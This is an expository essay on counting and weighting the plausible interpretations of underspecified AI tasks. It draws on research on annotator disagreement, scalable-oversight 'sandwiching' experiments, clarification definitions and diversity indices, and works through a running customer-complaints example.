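# Measuring how many plausible interpretations an open-ended AI task admits

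## Why count interpretations before judging the work

An instruction is underspecified when it does not settle which outputs would satisfy it. Many everyday requests to AI systems are underspecified because people leave out what seems obvious to them or what they have not yet decided. An interpretation is one way of filling in what the instruction leaves open, and an interpretation count is the number of distinct plausible interpretations that someone finds for a task. Researchers on question answering look for multiple interpretations to decide when a system should ask the user a clarifying question, and researchers on annotation do so to explain why careful annotators disagree. Interpretation counts also matter in experiments on overseeing AI, where people judge or direct the work of a system more capable than they are, because a disagreement about what the task was can look like a failure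 of judgement.

Suppose a manager asks a language model to "summarise last quarter's complaints and say what to fix first". "First" may mean the most frequent problem, the most severe, the quickest to fix or the most damaging to revenue. The company received 400 complaints about late parcels, 6 about a charger that overheats, 90 about a password page that an engineer could repair in an afternoon, and 25 about invoicing errors from the largest customers. The model summarises the complaints accurately and recommends fixing the late parcels first.

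One judge, who runs the warehouse, takes "first" to mean most frequent and passes the output. Another, who is responsible for product safety, takes it to mean most severe and fails the output, since the charger could set fire to a house. Neither has misunderstood the complaints or lacks expertise. The manager could settle their disagreement with one sentence saying which meaning was intended, while more time or care from the judges would not.

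### How often judges disagree for this reason

Disagreements of this kind appear in the data that developers use to train models on human preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two such datasets, each with at least 10,000 pairs of responses and several annotators per pair. Annotators diverged on about 39 percent of the pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. The researchers sorted samples of these divergences by hand and attributed 20 percent and 22 percent of them, respectively, to task underspecification. In one case, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other printed the line where such a server waits for a command. Each is a fair response to a different interpretation of the prompt. Multiplying the figures suggests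 that underspecification affects about 8 percent and 5 percent of all pairs, but this estimate is rough because the hand analysis covered at most 150 pairs from each dataset.

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) provides a more controlled demonstration. Participants labelled sentences X or Y after seeing one example of each label. Every sentence had two features, such as an animal and an outdoor location, and the examples fitted both. When the instruction named the feature that mattered, people scored perfectly on all but one of the six tasks. When it did not, their scores generally fell to about 50 percent, or chance. An experimenter who saw only the second set of scores might wrongly conclude that people cannot recognise an animal in a sentence.

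The one exception was the task about negation ("may" against "may not"), where people scored 100 percent without the informative instruction. Their instruction left two interpretations open, but everybody seems to have settled on the same one. A useful count therefore has to cover the interpretations people find plausible, which may be fewer than the wording allows.

Telling judges what the user wanted makes them agree more, but only modestly. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had people and language models compare pairs of responses to queries such as "Is coffee good for you?", with and without answers to follow-up questions such as whether the user has hypertension. The added context raised agreement by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points among the model judges and 3 to 5 among the people, and it sometimes reversed which of two models ranked higher. The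 small gain among people suggests that much of their disagreement had other causes. The reversals are more worrying for anyone comparing systems, because they mean the result depended on context the query left unstated.

### What an oversight experiment takes for granted

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) developed a way to study it called sandwiching, which uses a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts understand the task but lack some skill or knowledge that it needs. The model has most of that skill or knowledge, but nobody can rely on the model to apply it as intended. The non-experts work with the model under some method of oversight, without help from the experts, until they are confident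 in the result. The experts serve only as the reference at the end, when the method is scored by how close the non-experts came to what expert supervision would have achieved.

The first trial used answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school and professional exam questions, and from QuALITY, which asks about stories of about 5,000 words that participants had five minutes to consult. On MMLU, people alone got 57 percent right, the best version of the model alone got 66 percent, and people with the model got 75 percent, compared with an estimated 90 percent for experts. The corresponding figures on QuALITY were 49, 67, 77 and 94 percent.

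Subtracting one of these percentages from another makes sense only if "right" means the same thing for the participant, the model and the answer key. Bowman and colleagues ensured this by using "unambiguous multiple-choice questions", which they list as a limitation of their results.

In the same design, a non-expert doing the complaints task could use the model well, catch all its errors and still score nothing if they take "first" to mean most frequent and the expert takes it to mean most severe. But if the model takes "first" to mean most severe by default, a non-expert who accepts whatever it writes would get full marks from the same expert without exercising any oversight.

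Differences in interpretation can reverse the ranking of two methods. Let *q* be the probability that the non-expert, working with the model, reaches a correct answer under their own interpretation, and *s* the probability that the expert holds the same interpretation. If the two are independent, and if different interpretations always lead to different answers, the expected score is *q* × *s*. A method with *q* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.6 scores 0.54, while one with *q* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.8 scores 0.56 and ranks higher, although it is worse at what the experiment set out to test. This error does not average out over more tasks of the same kind. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly reports that annotators diverge systematically when tasks are ambiguous or underspecified.

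Researchers can avoid multiple interpretations by studying only tasks with a single clear answer, but these are often not the tasks for which people most need better oversight. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, with fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. It argues that research on making AI systems safe is full of fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a set of experiments implies about a future model. An oversight method's success on exam questions alone is weak evidence that it would work on such tasks.

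Another response is to keep the task open-ended but fix one interpretation that the model isn't shown. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) did this for website design in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. They wrote detailed requirements for existing websites and paired each set with a vague opening request, like "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". A simulated user knew the requirements, and the model had to ask questions to discover them. The score was the share of those requirements that appeared in the model's final document. Their method with GPT-5 scored 0.67, compared with 0.50 for ordinary conversation.

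Many different websites could fit the request about recipes, but the score is well defined because the researchers chose one as the intended interpretation and gave it to both the user and the evaluator. When a request comes from a real user's log, the experimenter may have no way to ask what the user meant, and the user may never have had a single interpretation in mind. To use such requests, the experimenter has to estimate how much participants' interpretations are likely to diverge.

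### Ambiguity, missing information, difficulty and openness

Disagreement between judges is a poor estimate of ambiguity by itself, because it has other causes. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares how language models and human annotators label texts, and finds that models and humans disagree mainly on texts where the humans also disagree with each other. The paper takes this as a sign that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the text or in the annotators' instructions. That is plausible, but texts that are hard without being ambiguous would produce the same pattern, since people and models would both make errors on them.

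Four conditions need separate names. The table gives a variant of the complaints task for each.

| Condition | Example | What two careful judges do | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity: several identifiable interpretations are plausible | "Say what to fix first" | They may split according to their interpretations | Saying which meaning of "first" applies |
| Missing information: a needed fact is absent | "Summarise the complaints in the usual file", with no sign of which file that is | They cannot tell whether the output covers the right complaints | Naming the file |
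| Difficulty: one interpretation, but the work is hard to do or check | "Count the complaints, in all eleven languages, that describe an injury" | One or both may make errors | More time, expertise or help |
| Openness of form: one interpretation, many acceptable outputs | "Describe the late-parcel complaints in one paragraph" | They can accept two quite different paragraphs | Nothing needs settling |

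The line between ambiguity and missing information is the least firm. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls a request semantically ambiguous if it allows several different answers, each potentially complete, and uses "underspecification" only for a request that has no solution until somebody supplies the missing information. Yet one of its examples of a missing requirement is "List top customers", where "top" could mean by revenue or by count. That is the same gap as "first", and a person could write down the likely options in a minute, so an interpretation count is informative. For "Use the latest dataset", another of its examples, there may be no short list to write, and counting interpretations would amount to counting the files on a disk.

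A task's difficulty can, at least in principle, be told apart from the number of interpretations it admits. QuALITY questions under a five-minute limit are hard, but each has one correct answer. Bowkis and colleagues give an example of the opposite case. A person can easily judge whether a picture contains a bus, but it is hard to state exact rules for doing so. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question like "Who won the championship in 2024?" calls for asking the user to clarify, while a well-defined question about an obscure fact calls for looking it up.

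Openness of form is probably the condition people most often mistake for ambiguity, and by one estimate it is very common. Malaviya and colleagues had a model label 3,580 queries from five collections used to test language models, allowing more than one label per query. The model marked 76 percent as open-ended, 19 percent as subjective, 18 percent as incomplete and under 2 percent as ambiguous. The 2 percent is too low as an estimate of how many queries admit several interpretations, because the ambiguous category is narrow. Its example is "What is a transformer?", while "What is the best team in the league?" was classed as incomplete and subjective, although "best" leaves open much the same thing as "first" does in the complaints task. The 76 percent is not a good estimate either, since a request for a summary is open-ended but may be clear about what the summary is for.

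Judges can still disagree about open-ended work because their tastes differ. Zhang and colleagues traced 38 percent and 44 percent of the disagreements they sorted to differences over length, which they categorized separately from underspecification of the task. A preference for short answers may or may not count as a separate interpretation, depending on how one defines the term.

A task can also be clear when the material it works on is ambiguous. Tamkin and colleagues give the sentence "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", with the clear task of saying whom "her" refers to. A customer complaint that says only "it did it again" is also ambiguous. It makes the summary harder to write but doesn't change what "first" could mean.

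### What "before judging" permits

A measure of interpretations is useful to an experiment only if it does not depend on the verdicts the experiment collects. If a researcher drops every task on which the judges disagreed, agreement on the remaining tasks is automatically higher, and the experiment loses tasks that were merely difficult as well as ambiguous ones. Counting interpretations before the work is judged avoids this, provided the researcher also decides beforehand how many interpretations are too many.

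A method can produce outputs and still count interpretations before judging the work, as long as nobody rates the outputs as good or bad. Some methods use only the instruction. A person or a model writes clarifications, each a version of the instruction that leaves one interpretation, and the researcher groups those that mean the same. Other methods also produce an output for each clarification, or several outputs for the original instruction, and measure how much the outputs differ. The agent trials of Pu and colleagues are a borderline case. They delete part of the instruction for a long task, have a model carry it out several times, and compare where the runs end up, but they also use each benchmark's own checks to see whether a run succeeded. No person judges the runs, but the checks presuppose the complete version of the task.

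Nahum and colleagues compared the two approaches on three collections of ambiguous and unambiguous inputs. They scored each method by how often it ranks an ambiguous input above an unambiguous one, where guessing would score 50 percent. The best instruction-only method scored 63.3 percent. The best method that generated answers scored 60.9 percent and produced 4 to 26 times as much text. Neither is far above guessing, and the 2.4-point difference is weak evidence for choosing one over the other.

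Their theoretical argument is more convincing. Answers add no information about ambiguity when each interpretation has its own fixed answer, and they mislead when it doesn't. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge may make the same guess under every interpretation, which hides the ambiguity. It may also change its answer when only the wording of a clarification changes, which makes the task look ambiguous when it isn't.

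Different interpretations can also correctly lead to the same answer. If late parcels are both the most frequent complaint and the most damaging to revenue, two of the interpretations of "first" produce the same recommendation. Comparing clarifications would reveal the difference between them, but comparing outputs would not. The better method depends on the purpose. Outputs are more useful for predicting judges' verdicts this quarter, because judges who hold either interpretation will agree on the recommendation. The same instruction may divide those judges next quarter if the most frequent complaint is no longer the most damaging.

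Researchers can collect interpretations by asking people what they take an instruction to mean or what they would ask before starting. They can also use an annotation scheme, a set of rules by which annotators record the interpretations of each item in a dataset. Or they can have a language model write out as many interpretations as they want, though it can supply only those it has learned. For example, *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) considers the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer differs between the 1967 and 2016 films, and the paper notes that some models may have learned about only one of them.

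## What counts as one interpretation

Counting interpretations requires a rule for when two people have the same one. If one judge takes "first" in the complaints task to mean the most frequent problem and another takes it to mean the problem with the most complaints, they share one interpretation. A judge who takes it to mean the most severe problem clearly has a different one. Counting complaints and counting the customers who complained are harder to classify, because the two methods are similar but can rank problems differently if one customer complains many times.

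Researchers have proposed formal rules that compare acceptable solutions, answers to questions, or the behaviour of programs. Each rule suits the tasks its designers had in mind but has problems with some open-ended tasks.

### Solutions that meet the stated requirements

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) defines ambiguity by comparing two sets of solutions. The set *H* contains every solution that meets the instruction's stated requirements. The set *A* contains the solutions that are actually acceptable, such as the programs that do what the user needs. The task is ambiguous if *H* contains all of *A* and at least one other solution.

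The complaints task states two requirements: a summary of last quarter's complaints and a problem to fix first. A report that recommends fixing the late parcels meets both, and so does one that recommends fixing the charger. If the manager meant the most severe problem, only the second report belongs to *A*, so the task is ambiguous.

One strength of this definition is that it doesn't count freedom of form as ambiguity. If the manager would be happy with any competent paragraph, all those paragraphs belong to both sets. The definition also separates the task's ambiguity from the performance of whoever attempts it. As Kobalczyk and colleagues point out, a model may produce widely varying outputs for a clear task because it makes things up or because the problem is too hard for it.

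However, the definition only determines whether a task is ambiguous, and the size of *H* doesn't give the number of interpretations. In one experiment, one player thinks of an animal and a language model tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. The researchers used a list of 500 animals to measure how many each question ruled out. At the start all 500 are possible solutions, but it would be odd to say that the game has 500 interpretations.

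The definition also assumes that someone has decided what is acceptable. If the manager has not decided what "first" means, there is no set *A* to compare with *H*. Kobalczyk and colleagues distinguish requirements, which a solution either meets or doesn't, from the user's preferences among solutions that meet them. But for a real request, someone still has to decide whether the manager's unstated dislike of bullet points is a requirement or a preference. If every such dislike counts as a requirement, hardly any request is unambiguous.

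### Answers and clarifications

Tang and colleagues provide a definition that does produce a count. It rests on three conditions for a valid clarification:

1. **Uniqueness.** The clarification has exactly one answer.
2. **Faithfulness.** That answer is also a valid answer to the original question.
3. **Answer equivalence.** Two clarifications are equivalent if they have the same answer.

If we add "in the 1967 animated film" to the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, the only answer is Sterling Holloway, who is also a valid answer to the original question. If we specify the 2016 film instead, the only answer is Scarlett Johansson. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" also has one answer, but that person did not voice the snake, so the question fails the second condition, that its answer must also be valid for the original question. Replacing "the snake" with its name,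 Kaa, changes a clarification's wording but not its answer, so both versions belong to the same class.

If every valid answer has at least one clarification, then valid answers and classes of clarifications correspond one to one, so a researcher can count either and get the same number. The proof matches each class with the answer that its members share. Exactly one such answer exists by the first and third conditions, and it is valid by the second. Two different classes cannot share an answer, because the third condition would have merged them. No valid answer is left over, because each has a clarification by assumption.

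The proof is short mainly because the third condition makes two clarifications equivalent whenever their answers match, whatever the clarifications mean. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a valid clarification could therefore have an unrelated meaning. For instance, Sterling Holloway voiced both the snake and Winnie the Pooh, so a question about who voiced Winnie the Pooh in 1966 technically satisfies all three conditions as a clarification of the question about the snake. In practice, they avoid such cases by generating each clarification from the original question and the answer together.

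The complaints task fits this account if "answer" means only the problem that the report puts first. The clarification "say which problem drew the most complaints" leads to the late parcels, and the other three meanings lead to the charger, the password page and the invoicing errors, so there are four answers and four interpretations. But if "answer" means the whole report, no clarification satisfies the first condition, because many reports could correctly put the late parcels first.

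### World ambiguity and model ambiguity

Tang and colleagues call the number of valid answers to a question its world ambiguity, which does not depend on who is answering. They distinguish it from model ambiguity, the number of those answers that a particular model has learned and can give. The question about the snake has a world ambiguity of two, but its model ambiguity is one for a model that has learned only about the 2016 film.

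To measure model ambiguity on factual questions, the researchers gave a model each reference clarification ten times and counted the answer as available if at least nine attempts produced it. Larger models generally had more of the valid answers available, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set. The researchers argue that a model should ask the user to clarify only if it has several valid answers available, answer if it has one, and abstain if it has none. Their CircleClar method estimates which answers are available when there is no reference list.

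Model ambiguity may be the right quantity for deciding what a model should do next, but an oversight experiment needs world ambiguity, because judges can hold interpretations that the model cannot act on. Suppose the model has the complaints but not the sales figures. It may identify "most damaging to revenue" as a possible meaning of "first" but be unable to work out which problem that is. Model ambiguity excludes this interpretation because it covers only those the model can answer, but the head of sales might still judge the report by it.

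World ambiguity is harder to observe. Tang and colleagues measured it using answers that human annotators had listed for an existing dataset, and found that some lists lacked valid interpretations while others contained unsupported ones. They corrected the lists by hand for 100 questions. An open-ended task has no such list to correct, so any count of its world ambiguity is an estimate based on answers from the people or models consulted.

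### Programs and test inputs

In programming, an interpretation specifies what a program should do with every input. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, treat two programs as equivalent if they produce identical outputs on all valid inputs. One of their examples, a requirement to delete "repeating" connections from a network, could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy and deleting the rest. Given the connections A–B, A–B and C–D, a program for the first interpretation leaves only C–D, and a program for the second leaves A–B and C–D. The two programs produce the same output when no connection repeats, but a single input on which they differ is enough to show that the interpretations differ.

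*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) groups programs into equivalence classes using a chosen set of test inputs, since nobody can try every input. Programs that give the same output on every test belong to the same class, and each class counts as one interpretation. The paper discusses a request for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and words. Tests that contain only whole numbers cannot distinguish a program that returns the largest whole number from one that returns the largest number of any kind. A list of just 1 and 2.5 can, because the first program returns 1 and the second returns 2.5.

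Adding a test can split a class but never merge two, so the count either rises or stays the same. The test that separates two interpretations may be one that few people would think of. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports a benchmark problem about two words in which two plausible interpretations require different outputs only when the second word is empty. In that case, one requires True and the other False. To find such inputs, Richter and Papadakis have a language model propose typical and extreme cases, which they then vary automatically, for example by changing the sign of a number.

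Comparing programs and comparing answers can give different counts when two interpretations have the same answer. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) call a question ambiguous only if its interpretations lead to different answers. One of their examples asks a database for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, where the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. If every horror film in the database had that budget, both interpretations would return the same list and the question would count as unambiguous. Adding one cheaper horror film to the database would make the two lists differ.

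Tang and colleagues merged interpretations that led to the same answer when they checked a question about who made the song "Total Eclipse of the Heart". Annotators had written six clarifications, four about who wrote or produced the song and two about who first recorded it. Writing and producing a song are different activities, but Jim Steinman did both, so the corrected list combines those four into one entry. It combines the other two into a second entry, because both led to Bonnie Tyler.

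In the complaints task, the quarter's complaints are the input, and each meaning of "first" is a rule for picking a problem from them. Comparing answers is therefore enough to count interpretations if all judges see the same complaints, but not if the study reuses the instruction in another quarter. For a robot, the input includes its physical surroundings. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of instructions for kitchen robots, treats "Pick up the cup" as potentially ambiguous when there are several cups but not when there is only one.

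### A criterion for open-ended work

Comparing outputs directly doesn't work for essays. Suppose the manager asks for an essay on whether the company should keep selling the charger. Ten writers who interpret the request the same way will produce ten different essays, so counting distinct outputs would give ten interpretations. Requiring each clarification to have a unique answer would give none, because no rewording of the request leaves exactly one acceptable essay.

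A better approach is to compare which outputs each interpretation would accept. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of how people understand descriptions of essays, such as "each claim has some evidence behind it". Each of 62 participants saw ten of the 50 descriptions and wrote one sentence about each, explaining how they would interpret or measure the quality described. Two coders then grouped together responses that would identify the same essays as satisfying the description. For example, one participant looked for facts, statistics, quotes or real-world examples behind each claim, another looked simply for examples or facts, and the coders put these responses in the same group.

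The rule can be extended from descriptions of essays to instructions. Two interpretations of a task differ if a judge would accept some output under one and reject it under the other. Holter and colleagues did not test this more general version, so it is a proposal here. In the charger example, one judge might take "should" to concern profit and another to concern the company's duty to its customers. An essay that considers only profit could pass under the first interpretation but would fail under the second, so the two count as separate interpretations regardless of how many essays the writers produce.

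The criterion includes the earlier accounts as special cases. Interpretations *i* and *j* are the same exactly when *A*(*i*) = *A*(*j*), where *A*(*i*) is the set of outputs acceptable under *i*. This is the rule of Tang and colleagues when each set contains a single answer, and the rule of Jia and colleagues when each set contains all the programs with a certain behaviour. The set *A* in the definition by Kobalczyk and colleagues is *A*(*i*) for the intended interpretation.

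This generality creates problems. One output can show that two interpretations differ, but showing that they are the same would require checking every possible output. Someone also has to judge which outputs are acceptable under an interpretation, and may get it wrong. Listing the points that an acceptable output must contain makes this judgment easier. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) discusses a benchmark for research reports whose makers derived such lists from expert articles, so that reports can be written in many ways and still be checked. The paper also notes that the benchmark is limited because it does not test whether a system can usefully redefine the question.

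Another drawback is that the criterion treats small and large differences alike. Two interpretations count as two whether they lead to the same verdict on almost every realistic output or on none. Some outputs may even satisfy every judge. For example, all four judges might pass a report that names the top problem under each meaning of "first", although each judge holds a different interpretation.

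In practice, a researcher can borrow the idea of a fixed set of tests by writing sample outputs in advance and treating two interpretations as the same if each sample satisfies both or neither. The samples should include at least one output suited to each candidate interpretation. If every sample recommended fixing the late parcels, none would satisfy "most severe" or "quickest to fix", and the researcher would wrongly merge the two.

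### Vague words and the choice of grain

Vague words make the criterion produce absurdly high counts. If the manager asks for a short summary, one judge may set the limit at 100 words and another at 101. Only the second would accept a 101-word summary, so the criterion would treat the two limits as different interpretations of "short", and would do the same for every other possible limit.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes this problem, vagueness, from ambiguity in the ordinary sense. An ambiguous word has several separate meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A word is vague when it is hard to decide whether it applies to a particular case. A word can be both, because someone who takes "harmful" to mean emotionally harmful may still be unsure whether a given remark was harmful. "First" in the complaints task is also both, since two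 judges who take it to mean "most severe" may still disagree about whether one serious burn outweighs fifty minor ones.

The simplest solution is to count "short" as one interpretation and measure disagreement about the limit separately, for instance by asking each judge for the longest summary they would call short. Holter and colleagues took a similar view when they designed their descriptions. They expected "Sentences don't run on for too long" to score 2 on a five-point scale of openness, where 2 means one clear interpretation with minor variation that would rarely change the outcome. But whether the variation changes the outcome depends on the outputs. Judges with limits of 100 and 300 words will agree about every summary if all the summaries in a study are under 100 words, and about none if they are all between 150 and 250.

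The number of interpretations also depends on how finely the researcher divides them, which is often called the grain. The table shows three ways of dividing the meanings of "first".

| What separates two interpretations | Interpretations of "first" | Count |
|---|---|---|
| The general aim | Reduce the most harm; get something done quickly | 2 |
| The measure | Most complaints; most severe; quickest to fix; most damaging to revenue | 4 |
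| The measure and how to calculate it | Complaints or customers; worst injury or total injuries; hours of work or days until release; revenue already lost or at risk | 8 |

None of these counts is wrong, so choosing among them requires a decision about what is useful. Kobalczyk and colleagues make a similar decision about which clarifying questions a model should ask. A clarifying question divides the possible solutions into groups, one for each answer the user could give. The most informative question would list every solution and ask which one the user wants, but it would be unnatural and tiring to answer. They therefore favour questions that have few possible answers and divide the solutions evenly.

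Holter and colleagues' data show how much groupings depend on how finely people divide responses, even when they follow the same rule. The researchers told coders to start a new group if a response introduced a different idea or committed to a procedure that the existing groups left open. Agreement between coders averaged only 0.24 on an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 is the level expected by chance. Coders disagreed partly because some responses combined several ideas and partly because it was unclear when extra detail justified a new group.

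The coders agreed much more on the number of groups than on the groups themselves. Their counts differed by at most one for 70 percent of the descriptions, and the reliability of the averaged count was 0.79, where 1 would be perfect. Descriptions that other participants judged more open also tended to have higher counts, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This is encouraging for a researcher who only wants to sort tasks by how ambiguous they are. But the 50 descriptions ranged from "Proper nouns are capitalized" to "The writing shows creative flair", and a wide range makes it easier for two coders to produce similar orderings. Reliability would probably be lower among tasks that are all moderately open. Similar counts also don't help someone who needs to know what the interpretations are, for example to tell participants which one to use.

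Before counting, a study should state how finely it will distinguish interpretations, and it should apply the same standard to every task. Otherwise, a task with eight interpretations may look more ambiguous than a task with four only because the coder drew finer distinctions.

### Which interpretations are plausible

"First" could also mean first in alphabetical order, which would put the charger at the top of the list. No manager would intend this interpretation, but it still counts under the criterion because an output could pass under it and fail under the others. Excluding such cases requires a plausibility threshold.

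Formal definitions give little help with setting a cutoff for which answers are valid. Tang and colleagues define valid answers as those with a probability above zero, but they note that a language model technically gives every possible text some probability. In practice, they therefore consider only outcomes with a "non-negligible" probability, which leaves open how small a probability is negligible.

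Their selection of questions is more informative. They rejected "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", which annotators had rewritten to be about 2014, 2016 and 2017, because "latest" has one answer and adding a year changes what the question covers. They rejected a question about who landed the first quadruple jump in figure skating for a similar reason, since one rewrite was about the first woman to do so. But they kept "Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable?", because botanists and cooks classify peppers differently.

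These decisions suggest that an added detail is a candidate interpretation if the instruction has no answer without it, but not if it merely narrows a complete instruction. For example, "what to fix first" has no answer until someone supplies a measure, but the skating question can be answered without adding "woman". This test still depends on context. If the question about iPhone software comes from a log recorded in 2016, the user wanted the latest version in 2016, and a judge who doesn't know the date may mark the right answer as wrong.

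Other researchers leave plausibility to judgement. Holter and colleagues instruct a language model to list ten interpretations that "a reasonable analyst would actually consider" and not to invent differences to fill the list. Saparina and Lapata expect at most five interpretations per question, but this is a practical limit on how many a system should list. Ambiguous questions in the two datasets they used for training had just over two answers on average and never more than four. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* excludes terms with several interpretations if one is clearly correct.

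The consequences of a mistake may also matter. *AmbiK*'s definition requires that a wrong choice could lead to undesirable consequences. This makes sense for a robot, which might reasonably check an unlikely interpretation if ignoring it could start a fire. In an experiment that measures disagreement between judges, an unlikely interpretation matters instead because one of the judges might hold it.

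The chance that at least one judge holds a given interpretation depends on the number of judges. If a share *p* of potential judges hold it, and the study picks *n* of them at random, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For an interpretation that 5 percent of potential judges hold, this is about 10 percent with two judges and 64 percent with twenty. A threshold of 5 percent may therefore be reasonable for a small study but too high for a large one.

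The researcher should count the interpretation used by the expert who provides the reference verdict, even if it is too rare to meet any such threshold, because it affects every participant's score. For example, if that expert is the product-safety specialist and takes "first" to mean most severe, that interpretation should count even if hardly anyone else would think of it.

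## Turning a set of interpretations into a number

Suppose ten people each write down what they take "first" to mean in the complaints task. Five say it means the problem with the most complaints, three the most severe, one the quickest to fix and one the most damaging to revenue. To compare this task with others, a researcher has to reduce the split of 5, 3, 1 and 1 to a single number, and several methods are reasonable.

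### Counts, entropy and effective numbers

The simplest number is the count, which is 4. It gives the same weight to an interpretation held by one judge as to one held by half the group. If 97 of 100 judges agreed and the other three each had a different interpretation, the count would also be 4, although two judges would rarely disagree. The count is still the right number for making a list of options to offer participants, because leaving out a rare interpretation makes the list incomplete.

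Entropy takes into account the share of people who hold each interpretation. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share for interpretation *i*, the entropy is −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>. The shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 contribute 0.35, 0.36, 0.23 and 0.23, which add up to 1.17 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and rises as people spread over more interpretations.

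Entropy in bits sets a lower limit on the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out a colleague's interpretation. Here the entropy is 1.17 nats, or 1.69 bits. The best plan is to ask about "most complaints" first, then "most severe", then one of the other two. That takes one question for five of the ten people, two questions for three of them and three questions for the remaining two, or 1.7 on average.

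Entropy is awkward for comparing tasks because it is logarithmic. Two equally common interpretations give 0.69 nats, four give 1.39 and sixteen give 2.77, so doubling the entropy squares the number of interpretations. Taking the exponential undoes the logarithm and gives the effective number of interpretations. For the complaints task, this is *e*<sup>1.17</sup> = 3.2, so the task has the same entropy as one with 3.2 equally common interpretations.

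Another effective number is the inverse of the sum of the squared shares. Here the squares add up to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.36, and the inverse of 0.36 is 2.8. Political scientists use the same calculation to describe how many parties a parliament effectively has. The sum is also the probability that two people picked at random would have the same interpretation, which would be 36 percent if these shares held in a large population.

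Ecologists use all three counts to describe how many species live in a place. *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* explains that these counts belong to one family, called Hill numbers, with the general formula (Σ *p*<sub>i</sub><sup>*q*</sup>)<sup>1/(1−*q*)</sup>. Setting *q* to 0 gives the plain count, and setting it to 2 gives the inverse of the summed squares. The formula is undefined at 1, but as *q* approaches 1 its value approaches the exponential of the entropy. Raising *q* gives rare interpretations less weight. The table compares the complaints task with four other splits.

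| Shares (percent) | Count | Entropy (nats) | Exponential of the entropy | Inverse of summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 10, 10 | 4 | 1.17 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4 | 1.39 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 4 | 0.94 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 50, 50 | 2 | 0.69 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The choice of measure can change which of two tasks looks more ambiguous. A split of 70, 10, 10 and 10 has a higher exponential entropy than an even split between two interpretations, but a slightly lower inverse of summed squares. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) argue that researchers have to choose how sensitive their measure should be to rare and common types. *Does Evenness Even Exist?*, however, finds no sign that these two measures show substantively different patterns in ecological data, and describes both as highly sensitive to chance in sampling. In a sample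 of ten people, that noise would obscure a reversal as small as the one in the table. Which of the two measures a study picks therefore probably matters less than choosing one in advance and keeping to it.

The summed squares have an advantage for an oversight experiment because they describe pairs of people, and the experiment scores a participant against an expert. But the figure of 36 percent is too high for two different people because it includes the chance of picking the same person twice. Ten people form 45 pairs. The five who share one interpretation form 10 agreeing pairs and the three who share another form 3, so 13 of the 45 pairs agree, or 29 percent. Cecconi, Gandolfi and Sastri (2008), in *A New Estimator for the Number of Species in a Population*, give the same estimate as a formula, Σ *m*<sub>i</sub>(*m*<sub>i</sub> − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1), where *m*<sub>i</sub> is the number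 of people holding interpretation *i* and *n* is the total number of people.

This 29 percent estimates *s*, the probability that a participant and the expert share an interpretation, provided that both come from the same population as the ten people. If the researchers have already chosen an expert, *s* is instead the share of participants who hold that expert's interpretation. It would be about 50 percent for an expert who looks for the most complaints and 10 percent for one who looks at revenue. A measure of spread doesn't show which interpretation the expert holds, so the researchers have to ask the expert.

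### Similar interpretations and the effect of grain

All these measures treat any two interpretations as equally different. *Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Taxonomic and Phylogenetic Diversity* (Gotelli, Chao and Colwell, 2024) gives the example of two woodlands with the same number of tree species in the same proportions. One contains only closely related oaks, while the other has oaks, maples and pines. The usual measures give both woodlands the same diversity, so ecologists have developed versions that also account for how different the species are.

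A natural way to measure the distance between two interpretations is how often they lead to different verdicts. Suppose that this quarter the overheating charger was also the problem most damaging to revenue. The three people who care about severity and the one who cares about revenue would then make the same recommendation, so the ten people would split 5, 4 and 1. The share of pairs that disagree would fall from 71 percent to 64 percent, and the lower figure is the better guide to this quarter's verdicts.

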